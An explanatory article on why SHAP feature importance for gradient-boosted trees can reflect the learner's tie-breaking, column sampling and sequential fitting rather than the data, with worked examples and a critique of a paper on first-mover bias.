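# When SHAP feature importance on gradient-boosted trees reflects the learner rather than the data

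## What does a SHAP score on a boosted tree model measure?

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) divides a machine-learning model's prediction among its features, the input columns of the data. Each feature's SHAP value is its share of the gap between that prediction and the model's average prediction. Analysts routinely apply SHAP to gradient-boosted trees, models that add up the outputs of many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones. *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) describes the usual workflow as training a model, computing SHAP values and reporting a ranking of the features. People then use the ranking to pick inputs for production systems, generate biomedical hypotheses and satisfy auditors.

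Suppose a table of house sales records floor area twice, once in square metres and once in square feet. Either column predicts the price equally well, but a boosted model trained on both may place every split on the metres column. Metres then gets a high SHAP score and feet gets zero, although nothing about the houses explains the difference. The documentation of XGBoost, a widely used program for boosted trees, describes the same edge case with two perfectly correlated features, where boosting leaves all the importance on one of them, while a random forest, which grows its trees independently, gives roughly half to each.

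Two procedures produce that zero, the training of the trees and the SHAP calculation, and it helps to work through both with numbers.

### How the trees get built

A regression tree splits the rows of a table by testing one column at a time, such as "area below 80 square metres", and assigns a number to each final group of rows, or leaf. Boosting adds such trees in sequence. With squared-error loss, each new tree fits the residuals, the differences between the true targets and the current predictions. For other losses, it uses the first and second derivatives of the loss at each row, written $g_i$ and $h_i$.

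Chen and Guestrin (2016), in *XGBoost*, score a candidate split by its split gain, the reduction in training loss that the split brings:

$$\text{gain}=\tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[s(L)+s(R)-s(L\cup R)\bigr]-\gamma,\qquad s(A)=\frac{G_A^2}{H_A+\lambda}$$

Here $L$ and $R$ are the rows sent left and right, $s(A)$ is the score of a group of rows $A$, and $G_A$ and $H_A$ are the sums of $g_i$ and $h_i$ over that group. The bracket adds the scores of the two new leaves and subtracts the score of the undivided group. The regularisation terms are $\lambda$, which shrinks large leaf values, and $\gamma$, which is a fixed penalty for an extra leaf. A leaf containing rows $A$ has the value $-G_A/(H_A+\lambda)$. The exact search tries every threshold of every feature and keeps the split with the highest gain.

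Four houses have areas of 50, 60, 100 and 120 square metres and prices of 10, 10, 20 and 20 in arbitrary units. The model starts by predicting the average price, 15, with $\lambda=1$ and $\gamma=0$. The loss is half the squared error, so $g_i$ is the prediction minus the target and $h_i$ is 1. The two small houses therefore have $g=5$ and the two large ones $g=-5$. Splitting between 60 and 100 square metres gives a gain of $\frac{1}{2}(100/3+100/3)$, or 33.3. Splitting at either of the other two thresholds gives 9.4.

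The gain depends only on which rows go left and which go right, so splitting on the square-feet column gives the same gain of 33.3. The split can use only one column, so the program chooses by a tie-breaking rule, such as column order. In this example, it chooses the square-metres column. The two leaves get values of −3.3 and +3.3, and the tree stops there because splitting either half again would have negative gain.

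Before adding those leaf values to the predictions, the model multiplies them by the learning rate, a number between 0 and 1 that limits how much any one tree can change the predictions. At a learning rate of 0.3, the predictions move from 15 to 14 for the small houses and 16 for the large ones, and the residuals shrink from 5 to 4. In the second tree, the two columns tie again at a lower gain of 21.3, and the same rule picks the same column. After ten trees, the predictions are about 10.5 and 19.5, and none of the trees uses the square-feet column.

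Two further settings can add randomness to this process. Row sampling grows each tree on a random fraction of the rows. Column sampling limits each tree, or each level or split within it, to a random fraction of the columns. In XGBoost the learning rate defaults to 0.3 and both sampling fractions default to 1, which means no sampling, so both copies are available at every split. With column sampling on, some trees will have feet available but not metres. Those trees will use feet, and its score will rise above zero even though the data have not changed.

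### Preferences that the data do not dictate

A model built on metres alone fits these sales exactly as well as one built on feet alone, or on any mixture of the two. The learner's inductive bias determines which of these models it produces. The computer scientist Tom Mitchell, quoted in *AI Biases as Asymmetries* (2025), defines inductive bias as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" beyond consistency with the training data. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) distinguishes this from regularisation, which gives up some fit in return for a simpler model. The terms $\lambda$ and $\gamma$ are regularisation, and they penalise a split on metres and a split on feet equally, so they cannot explain why the model uses one column rather than the other.

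One relevant preference is the greedy choice of a single feature per split. A linear model could put half its weight on a length in metres and half on the same length in feet, but a split can use only one of those columns. Because the learner looks only one split ahead, it can also miss features that matter only in combination. Suppose the target equals 1 when exactly one of two binary columns equals 1, and all four combinations are equally common. Any first split leaves the same average target on both sides, so its gain is zero, and a learner that requires positive gain makes no splits. Both columns then score zero even though together they determine the target completely. XGBoost's *Introduction to Boosted Trees* lists failures of this general sort as a limitation of adding one split, on one feature, at a time.

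Sequential fitting also matters. Each tree after the first fits the residuals left by earlier trees, so an early split changes how much later splits can gain. Caraker and colleagues argue that this favours whichever correlated feature was chosen first. It doesn't favour either feature when the two are exact copies. In the four-house example, the gain falls from 33.3 to 21.3 for both columns, so the choice between them still depends only on how the learner breaks ties.

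Other learners divide credit among correlated features differently. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, took real gene-expression data from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response as the sum of 40 genes out of 1,000, plus noise. They fitted two linear models to the same data and explained both with the same version of SHAP, so any difference in credit came from the learner. The lasso, whose penalty pushes coefficients to exactly zero, tended to pick a few genes out of each correlated group. The elastic net, which adds a second penalty on large coefficients, spread the credit across each group.

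Test error can't be used to tell which copy a model relies on. The metres model and the feet model give identical predictions on every new house as long as the two columns record the same measurement. Their predictions differ only if something breaks that link, such as a clerk typing metres into the feet column. Their feature rankings differ even when their predictions are identical.

### From predictions to SHAP values

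The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory, where it divides a joint payoff among the players. SHAP treats the features as players and the prediction as the payoff. Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018), in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, define the SHAP value of feature $i$ as

$$\phi_i=\frac{1}{M!}\sum_{\pi}\bigl[f_x(B_\pi\cup\{i\})-f_x(B_\pi)\bigr]$$

where $\pi$ runs over all $M!$ orders of the $M$ features, $B_\pi$ is the set of features that come before $i$ in that order, and $f_x(S)$ is the model's expected prediction when only the features in a set $S$ are known. In words: reveal the features one at a time, record how much the expected prediction moves when feature $i$ appears, and average over every possible order. The versions of SHAP differ in how they fill in the features not yet revealed; in the example that follows, where the two features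 are independent, the main versions agree.

In an example from the SHAP literature, a model predicts a risk of 80 for patients with both fever and cough and 0 for everyone else. The four combinations of symptoms are equally common, so the average prediction is 20. For a patient with both symptoms, knowing only about the fever raises the expected prediction to 40, halfway between 0 and 80, and knowing only about the cough does the same. Fever therefore contributes 40 − 20 = 20 if it is added first and 80 − 40 = 40 if it is added after cough. Its SHAP value is the average of the two, 30, and the same arithmetic gives 30 for cough. Together they account for the 60 points between the average prediction of 20 and this patient's prediction of 80.

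The same calculation for all four kinds of patient gives:

| Fever | Cough | Prediction | SHAP value of fever | SHAP value of cough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 80 | +30 | +30 |
| yes | no | 0 | +10 | −30 |
| no | yes | 0 | −30 | +10 |
| no | no | 0 | −10 | −10 |

Averaging a column of SHAP values as they stand would be useless, since both columns average to zero. Global SHAP importance is therefore the mean of their absolute values over a set of rows:

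$$\bar I_j=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{r=1}^{n}\left|\phi_j^{(r)}\right|$$

where $r$ runs over the $n$ rows. In the table it is 20 for fever and 20 for cough. This is the number behind most SHAP rankings.

The case for SHAP over older scores rests on three properties. Local accuracy means that a prediction's SHAP values plus the average prediction equal the prediction. Missingness means that a feature absent from the input gets no credit. Consistency means that if a model changes so that a feature has a larger effect, that feature's SHAP value does not fall. Lundberg and colleagues show that, given their definition of the expected prediction, no other way of dividing a prediction into additive shares has all three properties. To show how an older score can fail, they alter the model so that a cough adds 10 points whether or not there is a fever. For the patient with both symptoms, cough's SHAP value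 rises from 30 to 35, and its global score rises from 20 to 25, while fever's scores do not change. Adding up each feature's split gain, as was done before SHAP, gives cough less importance than fever in the altered model.

Caraker and colleagues point out that all three properties hold for one fixed model, $f$, and that retraining can change the SHAP values substantially while accuracy barely changes. Consistency does not guarantee credit for the neglected copy, because if a retrained model moves its splits from metres to feet, a faithful score has to move with them. The symmetry of Shapley values does not guarantee it either, because symmetry gives equal credit only to features that contribute equally, and the two columns in the ten-tree house model do not. The versions of SHAP commonly used for trees give metres about +4.5 for each large house and feet exactly 0, which correctly describes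 that model.

Local accuracy holds for the SHAP values in each row but not for the global scores used to rank features. In the fever table, the two global scores sum to 40, but the predictions lie on average only 30 points from their mean, because taking absolute values removes the cancellation between positive and negative SHAP values in the middle rows. The formula also does not use the true outcomes. SHAP importance is measured in units of prediction, so a feature that the model uses to fit noise gets credit just as a useful one does.

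### Three questions about importance

*xplainfi* (Burk, Ewald and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three things that feature importance can describe: how one fixed model uses its features, how much the models that a learning algorithm produces tend to rely on them, and how the features relate to the target in the population from which the data came. A SHAP ranking from a single boosted model describes how that model uses its features.

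Answering the question about the procedure requires more than one model. Golchian and Wright (2025), in *Imputation Uncertainty in Interpretable Machine Learning Methods*, refit XGBoost on resampled data and average the explanations, using 15 refits in their wine-quality example. They split the expected squared error of an explanation, measured against the explanation of the true function, into squared bias plus variance across refits. Averaging reduces the variance but not the bias. With the two area columns and a fixed tie-breaking rule, every refit on default settings picks metres, so feet always scores zero. This consistency comes from the tie-breaking rule and is not evidence about houses.

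A feature's importance to the learner can differ from its importance in the population, by an amount that depends on how well the learner suits the data. *Bridging extrinsic and intrinsic variable importance* (2026) compares the two in simulations, using a measure based on leaving a feature out. For a linear model fitted to data that it matched poorly, the estimated importance stayed within about 0.002 of the reference value for that learner, but the learner's reliance on the feature was a poor guide to the feature's importance in the population.

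Whether a feature matters in the data depends on what "irrelevant" means. *Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) defines several senses. A feature is marginally irrelevant if it is statistically independent of the target, and conditionally irrelevant if it adds no information once all the other features are known. In the house data, each area column predicts price on its own, so both are marginally relevant. Each is also redundant given the other, so both are conditionally irrelevant. Depending on the sense, the data support "both matter" or "neither is needed given the other", but never "metres matters and feet does not". The paper proves that irrelevance to the function and conditional irrelevance coincide under certain conditions. One is that the other features do not already determine the feature in question, and a duplicate column violates it.

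These questions are easy to confuse when reading a real ranking. The XGBoost tutorial that describes the two-copies case also trains a model on 84 arthritis patients, with age entered as a number, as ten-year bands and as a young/old flag. Age in years accounted for 62% of the total split gain (an importance score from training, not SHAP), and each ten-year band accounted for less than 2%. The tutorial concludes that the algorithm chose the best of the overlapping features. It then runs a chi-squared test of age against marked improvement and misreads the statistic as a correlation. The test's p-value is 0.45, which is no evidence of an association. The test is weak because it treats 36 distinct ages as unrelated categories, so age may still matter. The 62% can't settle the question, because it only describes how much one model used age, and that model was trained for ten rounds of boosting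 at a learning rate of 1 and scored on the same 84 patients.

None of these kinds of importance is a causal effect. Burk and colleagues say this about the predictive measures in their software, and the same reason applies to SHAP. Floor area could predict price perfectly in past sales partly because large houses are in expensive districts, but the sales records alone would not show how much an extension adds to the value of a given house. Raskutti and colleagues prove that statistical and causal irrelevance coincide when a feature's values are assigned at random, as in an experiment, but the floor areas of houses are not assigned that way.

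## Why can swapping two columns move the credit from one feature to its copy?

The two floor-area columns tie at every split, so the program's tie-breaking rule determines which one gets the credit. In *A Theory of the Mechanics of Information*, Hazard, Resnick and colleagues (2026) describe what looks like the same situation in LightGBM, Microsoft's program for gradient-boosted trees. They generated a data set with four features. A, C and D came from uniform random distributions of different scales, and B was a copy of A with a very small amount of noise added. When they trained LightGBM on the data, B had no importance in the SHAP scores. When they changed the order of the features, B became important and A scored zero.

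Section 11.2 of the paper, which reports the experiment, omits the formula for the target, the sample size, the noise level, the LightGBM settings and the number of runs. The sample size and noise level are the most serious gaps, because together they determine whether the possible splits on A and B differ at all. The authors work at Howso, whose own importance measure is the alternative in the experiment, and they report that it avoided the problem. This is a reason for caution about the comparison, but less so about the LightGBM result, which follows from how the trees are built and which anyone can try to reproduce with a few lines of code. The different scales can't explain the swap, since A and B have the same scale.

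### Credit follows position

Suppose first that B is an exact duplicate of A. Swapping the two columns then changes only the headings, because the numbers are identical. A program that trains on the numbers and ignores the headings will build the same model, with its splits in the same column positions. The SHAP scores stay in those positions too, so A and B exchange scores.

This argument applies to any learner with a fixed random seed, including one that divides the credit between the two copies. If the first column gets 60% and the second 40%, swapping the columns also swaps the two features' percentages. The reversal alone therefore reveals little about LightGBM. The informative result is that one column got all the credit and the other got none.

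*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), a mathematical treatment of rankings under correlation, calls a ranking *faithful* to a model if it puts one feature above another whenever the model's scores do. It calls a ranking *stable* if it is the same for every model. A faithful ranking has to put A above B before the swap and B above A after it, so it can't also be stable.

In the Howso data B was not an exact duplicate, and swapping the columns did change the table slightly. An example with eight rows shows why a slight change can make no difference:

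| Row | A | B | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.07 | 0.072 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.18 | 0.179 | 3 |
| 3 | 0.31 | 0.311 | 2 |
| 4 | 0.42 | 0.418 | 9 |
| 5 | 0.55 | 0.552 | 10 |
| 6 | 0.66 | 0.659 | 11 |
| 7 | 0.79 | 0.791 | 9 |
| 8 | 0.93 | 0.928 | 10 |

The model starts by predicting the average target, 7. With the same loss and the same regularisation as in the four-house example ($\lambda=1$, $\gamma=0$), the seven possible splits on each column have these gains:

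| Rows sent left | Gain from A | Gain from B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.8 | 7.8 |
| 1 to 2 | 19.3 | 19.3 |
| 1 to 3 | 40.8 | 40.8 |
| 1 to 4 | 28.8 | 28.8 |
| 1 to 5 | 16.9 | 16.9 |
| 1 to 6 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 1 to 7 | 2.8 | 2.8 |

The noise changed all eight values of B but not the order of the rows, so a threshold on B can split the rows into the same groups as a threshold on A, with the same gain. This would also hold if B were the logarithm of A, or any other function that always increases with A.

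Columns A and B have the same best split, between rows 3 and 4, with a gain of 40.8. As with the floor-area columns, the tie recurs in every later tree. It also recurs at every node, and row sampling doesn't break it, because any subset of the rows has the same order in A as in B. A learner that always breaks ties in favour of the earlier column will therefore use A for every split, or B if the columns are swapped.

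### How the programs break ties

XGBoost has such a rule. Debian's copy of *param.h*, a source file from XGBoost 3.0.4, contains the code that compares each candidate split with the best one found so far. If the candidate's column comes later in the table than the best split's, the candidate needs a strictly higher gain to replace it. If the candidate's column comes earlier, an equal gain is enough. The lower column number therefore wins a tie, whatever order the search goes in.

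A comment beside the code describes this as "Not the best way, but helps to give consistent result" when several processor threads search at once. Threads finish in an unpredictable order, so if the first to report a gain of 40.8 won, two runs on the same data could choose different columns. The file belongs to XGBoost's plug-in for graphics chips and other accelerators, where it replaces the equivalent structure in the main program. It stores gains as 32-bit floating-point numbers, which hold about seven significant digits. Gains that differ only beyond that precision count as equal, so the earlier column is sometimes chosen even when the exact gains differ slightly.

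LightGBM also breaks exact ties in favor of the column with the lower index. This explains the Howso result if A came before B in the first run and after it in the second. By default, CatBoost, another widely used boosting program, adds random noise to the scores of candidate splits before comparing them. Exact duplicates then rarely get equal scores, and the column it chooses can change from one split to the next.

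Decision trees in scikit-learn, a general machine-learning library for Python, break ties between features at random. Lemaître (2018), in *How does the random state influence the decision tree splits?*, explained on the library's mailing list that the trees shuffle the features before each search, even when the search covers all of them. A tie goes to whichever feature the shuffle puts first. The official description of the random seed setting, which OpenML reproduces, confirms that the shuffle happens at every split. Lemaître also mentioned a proposal to make the library always choose the same feature in a tie, which would have made the trees easier to reproduce but would also have given one duplicate all the credit.

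Users have noticed the difference between the programs. In a GitHub discussion, *Why does sklearn tree model "split" feature importance within identical features?*, a user found it more sensible to pick one of the identical features and give the others zero importance, as XGBoost does. One reply attributed scikit-learn's behaviour to an arbitrary choice between splits of equal gain and suggested choosing the feature with the lowest column index instead. Another pointed out that features that put the rows in the same order should behave like identical features, as they do in the eight-row table.

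Scikit-learn's more even division of the credit comes from the shuffle, just as XGBoost's 100-to-0 division comes from the column index, so the more even division is not a better measurement of the data. An even split looks more reasonable for two duplicates, but scikit-learn would divide the credit the same way if one column were the original measurement and the other a transcript of it.

Ties also arise between unrelated features. When a node (a group of rows a tree is about to split) contains only two rows, the only possible split separates them, and every column in which they differ gives that split the same gain. XGBoost then uses the first such column. Deep trees on small data sets can contain many of these nodes, so columns near the left of the table can get a little credit purely from their position.

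In that situation, reordering the columns changes the predictions as well as the scores, because unrelated columns send new rows to different branches. A near-duplicate can have the same effect on a smaller scale. In the eight-row table, if thresholds are set midway between neighbouring values, the best threshold is 0.365 on A and 0.3645 on B. A new row with A at 0.366 and B at 0.364 goes right in the model that splits on A and left in the model that splits on B. Users have run into order effects of some kind in LightGBM. Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / microsoft/LightGBM issues and pull requests* lists a question headed "Column order impacting the predictions of LGBM (regression)".

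### What column sampling does to the split

How much credit column sampling moves to the second copy depends on the sampling fraction. Suppose each column is available to each tree with probability $r$, independently of the others, and a tree uses one of the two copies whenever it can. A comes first, so a tree uses A whenever A is available, which has probability $r$. A tree uses B only when B is available and A is not, which has probability $r(1-r)$. Among the trees that use either copy, the fraction that use A is

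$$\frac{r}{r+r(1-r)}=\frac{1}{2-r}$$

| Sampling fraction $r$ | Trees using the first copy | Trees using the second copy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 0.8 | 83% | 17% |
| 0.5 | 67% | 33% |
| 0.2 | 56% | 44% |
| 0.1 | 53% | 47% |

Sampling a smaller fraction of the columns narrows the gap between the two copies, but the first keeps an advantage at every $r$ above zero. If the program draws new columns at each split instead of each tree, the same fractions apply to splits.

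In practice the programs draw a fixed number of columns without replacement, so drawing one copy makes drawing the other less likely. This matters when the table has few columns. With four columns, as in the Howso data, and two drawn for each tree, there are six possible pairs. Three include A and two include B without A, so A gets 60% of the trees that use either copy. With 100 columns and 50 drawn, A's share is 66.4%, close to the formula's two thirds.

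The four-column case also suggests that the Howso run's missing settings included little or no column sampling. If LightGBM had drawn two columns for each tree, B would have been available without A in a third of the trees, and its score would almost certainly have been above zero.

A share of the trees is not quite a share of the credit, because early trees do more of the work. Take a target that a single split captures completely, with no regularisation and enough trees to fit it. The first tree that uses either copy supplies a fraction $\eta$ of the final prediction's departure from the average, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. The next supplies $\eta(1-\eta)$, and so on. A's share of the global SHAP importance then averages $p=1/(2-r)$ over many models, but in any one model it varies around that average with variance

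$$p(1-p)\,\frac{\eta}{2-\eta}$$

At $r=0.5$ and a learning rate of 0.3, the standard deviation is about 20 percentage points, and B outscores A in roughly one model in five. At a learning rate of 0.05, the standard deviation is 7.5 points, and B seldom outscores A. A user who trains one model with column sampling on can therefore see either feature ranked first, and only the average over many seeds shows the first column's advantage.

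For exact duplicates, the calculation does not depend on which copy the earlier trees used, because each tree lowers both copies' gains equally. Correlated features that are not duplicates are harder to analyze. *The Attribution Impossibility* also includes a derivation that assumes the choice between features in each tree is roughly independent of earlier choices, but only for small learning rates. Caraker and colleagues expect column sampling to weaken, but not eliminate, the advantage of the feature that boosting used early. Their method trains models with sampling fractions between 0.1 and 0.5, which for two exact duplicates would give the first column between 53% and 67% of the trees.

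### How much noise it takes to break a tie

In the eight-row table, the noise was too small to reorder the rows. Suppose instead that the noise changes B to 0.40 in row 3 and 0.38 in row 4. Then no threshold on B separates the three low targets from the five high ones. B's best split sends rows 1 to 4 left, with a gain of 28.8, compared with 40.8 for A, so the learner uses A for the first split regardless of column order.

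Noise can also help a copy by chance. If it swaps only rows 6 and 7 in B, the gain from B's split that sends six rows left rises from 6.0 to 11.7, because row 7 has a lower target than row 6. The first split is still a tie at 40.8, since no row has crossed its threshold, but a later split could go to B because its gain is higher. That higher gain comes from fitting these eight rows slightly better and may not carry over to new ones.

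Binning can restore a tie that the noise has broken. According to its documentation, LightGBM groups continuous values into discrete bins before it searches for splits, which saves time because it tries only the boundaries between bins. If the eight rows are put into four bins of two, rows 3 and 4 share a bin even in the version of B that swaps them, so A and B again have identical bins. Both columns then offer gains of 19.3, 28.8 and 6.0 at the three boundaries, and the tie-breaking rule decides between them at 28.8.

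For a larger table, what matters is the size of the noise compared with the gaps between neighbouring values. Let A be uniform between 0 and 1 with $n$ rows, so that neighbours are about $1/n$ apart, and let B add normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. As long as $\sigma$ is much smaller than the gaps, the chance that the noise reverses any given pair of neighbours is approximately

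$$\frac{n\sigma}{\sqrt{\pi}}$$

With 1,000 rows and noise of one millionth of the range, the chance that A and B disagree at a given threshold is about 1 in 1,800. An exact search has 999 thresholds, and the chance that A and B agree at all of them is about 57%. LightGBM uses at most 255 bins by default, which leaves 254 boundaries and raises the chance of complete agreement to about 87%. Even when the columns disagree somewhere, most of the splits the trees use will still be ties.

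If the noise is a thousandth of the range and the table has 100,000 rows, a threshold at the middle of the scale puts about 80 rows on different sides in A and in B. Binning can't remove a difference of that size, because rows cross each bin boundary too. The two gains will almost always differ, and the learner splits on the feature with the higher gain regardless of column order.

Whether noise counts as "very small" therefore depends on the number of rows. Noise that leaves many ties in a table of a thousand rows may break most of them in a table of ten million. The complete reversal in the Howso experiment suggests that its noise was small enough, for its number of rows, to leave A and B tied at nearly every split that LightGBM used. Repeating the experiment with gradually increasing noise would show how much noise it takes before column order stops mattering.

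Rounding can also affect which column is chosen. A column and its negative can divide the rows into the same two groups, but the program may add up the residuals from opposite ends, and floating-point sums depend slightly on the order of addition. The two gains can then differ in the last digit, and the program picks the column with the larger gain unless it rounds the difference away when storing the gains. Exact duplicates avoid this as long as the program performs the same additions in the same order for both. Caraker and colleagues say that the choice among strongly correlated features in general rests on marginal numerical differences and is "effectively arbitrary".

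Most correlated features in real tables are too different to tie in the large nodes near the top of a tree. In a thread on the XGBoost forum, *Hightly correlated features with different feature importance*, a user reported two features with a correlation of 0.99 and very different importance. If that correlation comes from noise added to a uniformly distributed feature, the noise has a standard deviation of about 4% of the feature's range. A threshold in the middle of the range then puts about 33 of every 1,000 rows on different sides depending on which column is used. Swapping columns that differ this much should have little effect on the ranking, so the tie-breaking rule probably doesn't explain the lopsided scores.

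## How does boosting concentrate credit among correlated features?

Caraker and colleagues argue that boosting concentrates credit on whichever correlated feature it happens to use early, which they call first-mover bias. A tree that splits on feature A removes part of A's signal from the residuals. Feature B carries much of the same signal, so its later gains fall too. In their account, A still keeps a slight edge from having been fitted first, and that edge compounds over hundreds of trees. Column order can't explain why one of two such features scores far higher in a large table, because even features with a correlation of 0.99 rarely offer splits of equal gain.

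If an early split on a feature causes later splits on the same feature, then among features whose correlation is close to 1, the one in the first split should have higher SHAP importance on average, and the gap should grow with the number of trees. Unequal credit alone would not confirm this, because a feature can also get more credit by predicting slightly better in the sample at hand. Confirming it requires evidence that the early split causes the later ones.

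### A two-step example

Caraker and colleagues show the mechanism by replacing the trees with straight lines. Let A and B each have variance 1 and correlation $\rho$, and let the target be $y=A+\varepsilon$, where the noise $\varepsilon$ is unrelated to either feature. Each step regresses the residual on one feature and adds the fitted line, multiplied by the learning rate $\eta$, to the model. The gain from a feature is its squared covariance with the residual.

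Suppose the first step uses A. The regression coefficient is 1, the model becomes $\eta A$, and the residual is $(1-\eta)A+\varepsilon$. At the second step the gains are

$$\text{gain}(A)=(1-\eta)^2,\qquad \text{gain}(B)=\rho^2(1-\eta)^2,\qquad \frac{\text{gain}(A)}{\text{gain}(B)}=\frac{1}{\rho^2}$$

At $\rho=0.9$ the ratio is about 1.23, so the second step uses A again and B gets no credit. The paper presents this ratio as the starting point of first-mover bias.

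However, the ratio was already $1/\rho^2$ before the first step, when the gains were 1 and $\rho^2$. A has the higher gain because the target is A plus noise, and the first step shrank both gains by the same factor. To see whether going first helps, start with B instead. The coefficient is then $\rho$, the residual is $A-\eta\rho B+\varepsilon$, and the ratio becomes

$$\frac{\text{gain}(A)}{\text{gain}(B)}=\frac{(1-\eta\rho^2)^2}{\rho^2(1-\eta)^2}$$

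With $\rho=0.9$ and $\eta=0.3$ this is 1.44. Using B first has widened A's lead, which is the reverse of a first-mover advantage.

An experiment in the same paper tests trees on nearly this case. The target is twice one feature plus noise, and a second feature merely correlates with the first at 0.9. Every method ranked the first feature highest in all 50 repetitions. A tuned XGBoost model gave the second feature 6.8% of the credit, and a much larger one gave it 8.4%. If the large model kept its usual column-sampling fractions of 0.1 to 0.5, each of its trees could use only one of the two features, and about half of the trees had to use the second. The second feature's small share of the credit would then suggest that later trees largely corrected the earlier ones.

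### When both features matter equally

First-mover bias is supposed to arise between equally useful features, so a fairer example has the target $y=(A+B)/2$. Caraker and colleagues concede that their linear example shows no concentration of credit with this target. After each step, the feature that step did not use can explain slightly more of the remaining error, so boosting alternates between $A$ and $B$.

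The arithmetic for $\rho=0.9$ and $\eta=0.3$ shows how quickly the weights even out. Both features start with a covariance of 0.95 with the target, and the first step uses A by a tie-breaking rule:

| Step | Feature used | Weight on A | Weight on B | Covariance left with A | Covariance left with B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0.285 | 0 | 0.665 | 0.694 |
| 2 | B | 0.285 | 0.208 | 0.478 | 0.485 |
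| 3 | B | 0.285 | 0.354 | 0.347 | 0.340 |
| 4 | A | 0.389 | 0.354 | 0.243 | 0.246 |
| 5 | B | 0.389 | 0.428 | 0.176 | 0.172 |
| 6 | A | 0.442 | 0.428 | 0.123 | 0.125 |

Boosting uses B twice in a row, so the features don't strictly alternate, but each step on a feature reduces that feature's own gain more than the other's. Both weights approach 0.5, the least-squares solution. That solution is unique as long as $\rho$ is below 1, and linear boosting reaches it whichever feature it uses first. More steps therefore make the credit more equal in this example, the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts.

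The gain ratio $1/\rho^2$ also shrinks towards 1 as the correlation rises, from 1.02 at $\rho=0.99$ to 1.002 at $\rho=0.999$. Because the learner takes the split with the highest gain however narrow the margin, a feature with a tiny lead can still win every split and get far more credit. For exact copies the gains are equal, and only the tie-breaking rule decides which copy is used.

Real trees differ from straight lines, and Caraker and colleagues name three differences that they believe break the alternation:

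- Splits at a threshold produce gains that don't alternate as cleanly as regression gains.
- In a tree with several levels, the feature at the root affects which features are useful further down.
- Column sampling leaves some features out of each tree, so one feature can build up a lead by chance, which then compounds.

They give no derivation for any of these, and it isn't obvious that all three increase concentration. For example, suppose the features are normally distributed with $\rho=0.9$, the target is $(A+B)/2$, and the root splits A at its median. Within each half, the correlation with the target is then 0.935 for A and 0.951 for B. Correlation is only a rough guide to split gain, but here it suggests that the next split will use B, because the root has already removed much of A's variation. With column sampling, a chance run of splits on A would leave B with the higher gain in the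 linear example, and B would catch up as soon as a tree had both columns available.

### Does more boosting concentrate credit?

The most direct evidence comes from an experiment by Caraker and colleagues that varied the number of trees. They took a group of five equally important features with correlation 0.9 and measured the largest importance in the group as a fraction of the group's total, which would be 0.2 if the shares were equal. Across 50 repetitions, this fraction rose steadily as a single model gained trees, but it stayed flat when they spread the same total number of trees over independently trained models and averaged the scores.

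Averaging partly explains the flat line. If A gets 60% of the credit in one model and B gets 60% in another, their average is more even than either, whatever caused the imbalance. The rising line for the single model is better evidence, although it has another possible explanation.

At $\rho=0.9$, the sum of two such features has a variance of 3.8 and their difference a variance of 0.2. In linear boosting, the first few steps fit most of the sum, but the difference takes much longer. In any finite sample, the noise in the target correlates slightly with that difference. Fitting this correlation moves weight from one feature to the other, so long training can concentrate credit even if the first split has no lasting effect. The same problem arises when estimating separate coefficients for correlated predictors, and it also gets worse as the correlation rises.

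A simple experiment could distinguish the two explanations. It would keep the data and random seed fixed, force the first tree to split on A in one run and on B in another, and train the remaining trees as usual. The credit should follow the forced split under first-mover bias, whereas the same feature should get more credit in both runs if the model is fitting sampling noise. Caraker and colleagues do not report this test, but they did cross seven data samples with seven model seeds at $\rho=0.9$. For a tuned single model, the seed accounted for 40.6% of the variance in importance and the data sample for 37.6%, with the remainder unexplained. Sampling noise in the full data set therefore can't explain all of the variance. The seed's effect may not come entirely from first-mover bias, though, because a new seed can also change the hyperparameters and the rows that each tree sees.

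### One very large model against many small ones

The paper's main experiment compares one XGBoost model of about 15,000 trees with sets of smaller models trained independently. The data have 5,000 rows and 50 features in ten groups of five, and features are correlated only within their group. The target is a weighted sum of the group averages, with weights from 2.0 down to 0, plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. Caraker and colleagues generated new data and retrained all the models 50 times at each of five correlation levels.

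They measured stability as the average rank correlation between the importance rankings from different repetitions. They also measured spread, the standard deviation of importance within a group divided by the group's mean, so a lower spread means more equal credit. The table compares the best of 30 tuned models ("tuned"), the 15,000-tree model ("large") and the average SHAP values of 30 models that differ only in their random seeds ("averaged"):

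| Correlation | Stability, tuned | Stability, large | Stability, averaged | Spread, tuned | Spread, large | Spread, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.972 | 0.955 | 0.975 | 0.163 | 0.170 | 0.169 |
| 0.5 | 0.974 | 0.967 | 0.979 | 0.179 | 0.187 | 0.169 |
| 0.7 | 0.967 | 0.958 | 0.978 | 0.203 | 0.213 | 0.178 |
| 0.9 | 0.958 | 0.938 | 0.978 | 0.232 | 0.258 | 0.180 |
| 0.95 | 0.952 | 0.927 | 0.980 | 0.236 | 0.277 | 0.159 |

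The large model has the lowest stability at every correlation level, even when the features are uncorrelated and first-mover bias cannot arise. The paper takes this ranking as strong evidence that sequential training is to blame, but the large model's gap to the averaged models clearly exceeds its zero-correlation value only at correlations of 0.9 and 0.95. The gap is 0.020 at a correlation of 0, 0.012 at 0.5, 0.020 at 0.7, 0.040 at 0.9 and 0.053 at 0.95. The paper also says the large model's stability falls monotonically with correlation, but it rises from 0.955 to 0.967 before it falls.

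The large model also predicts badly. Its root-mean-square error is between 0.73 and 0.77, compared with about 0.61 for the tuned model and a minimum of 0.5 from noise alone. After subtracting the noise variance, its squared error is 2.3 to 2.8 times the tuned model's. This poor fit could make its rankings unstable for reasons unrelated to the order of its splits, but it doesn't explain why they become less stable as the correlation rises, because the large model's error falls slightly over the same range.

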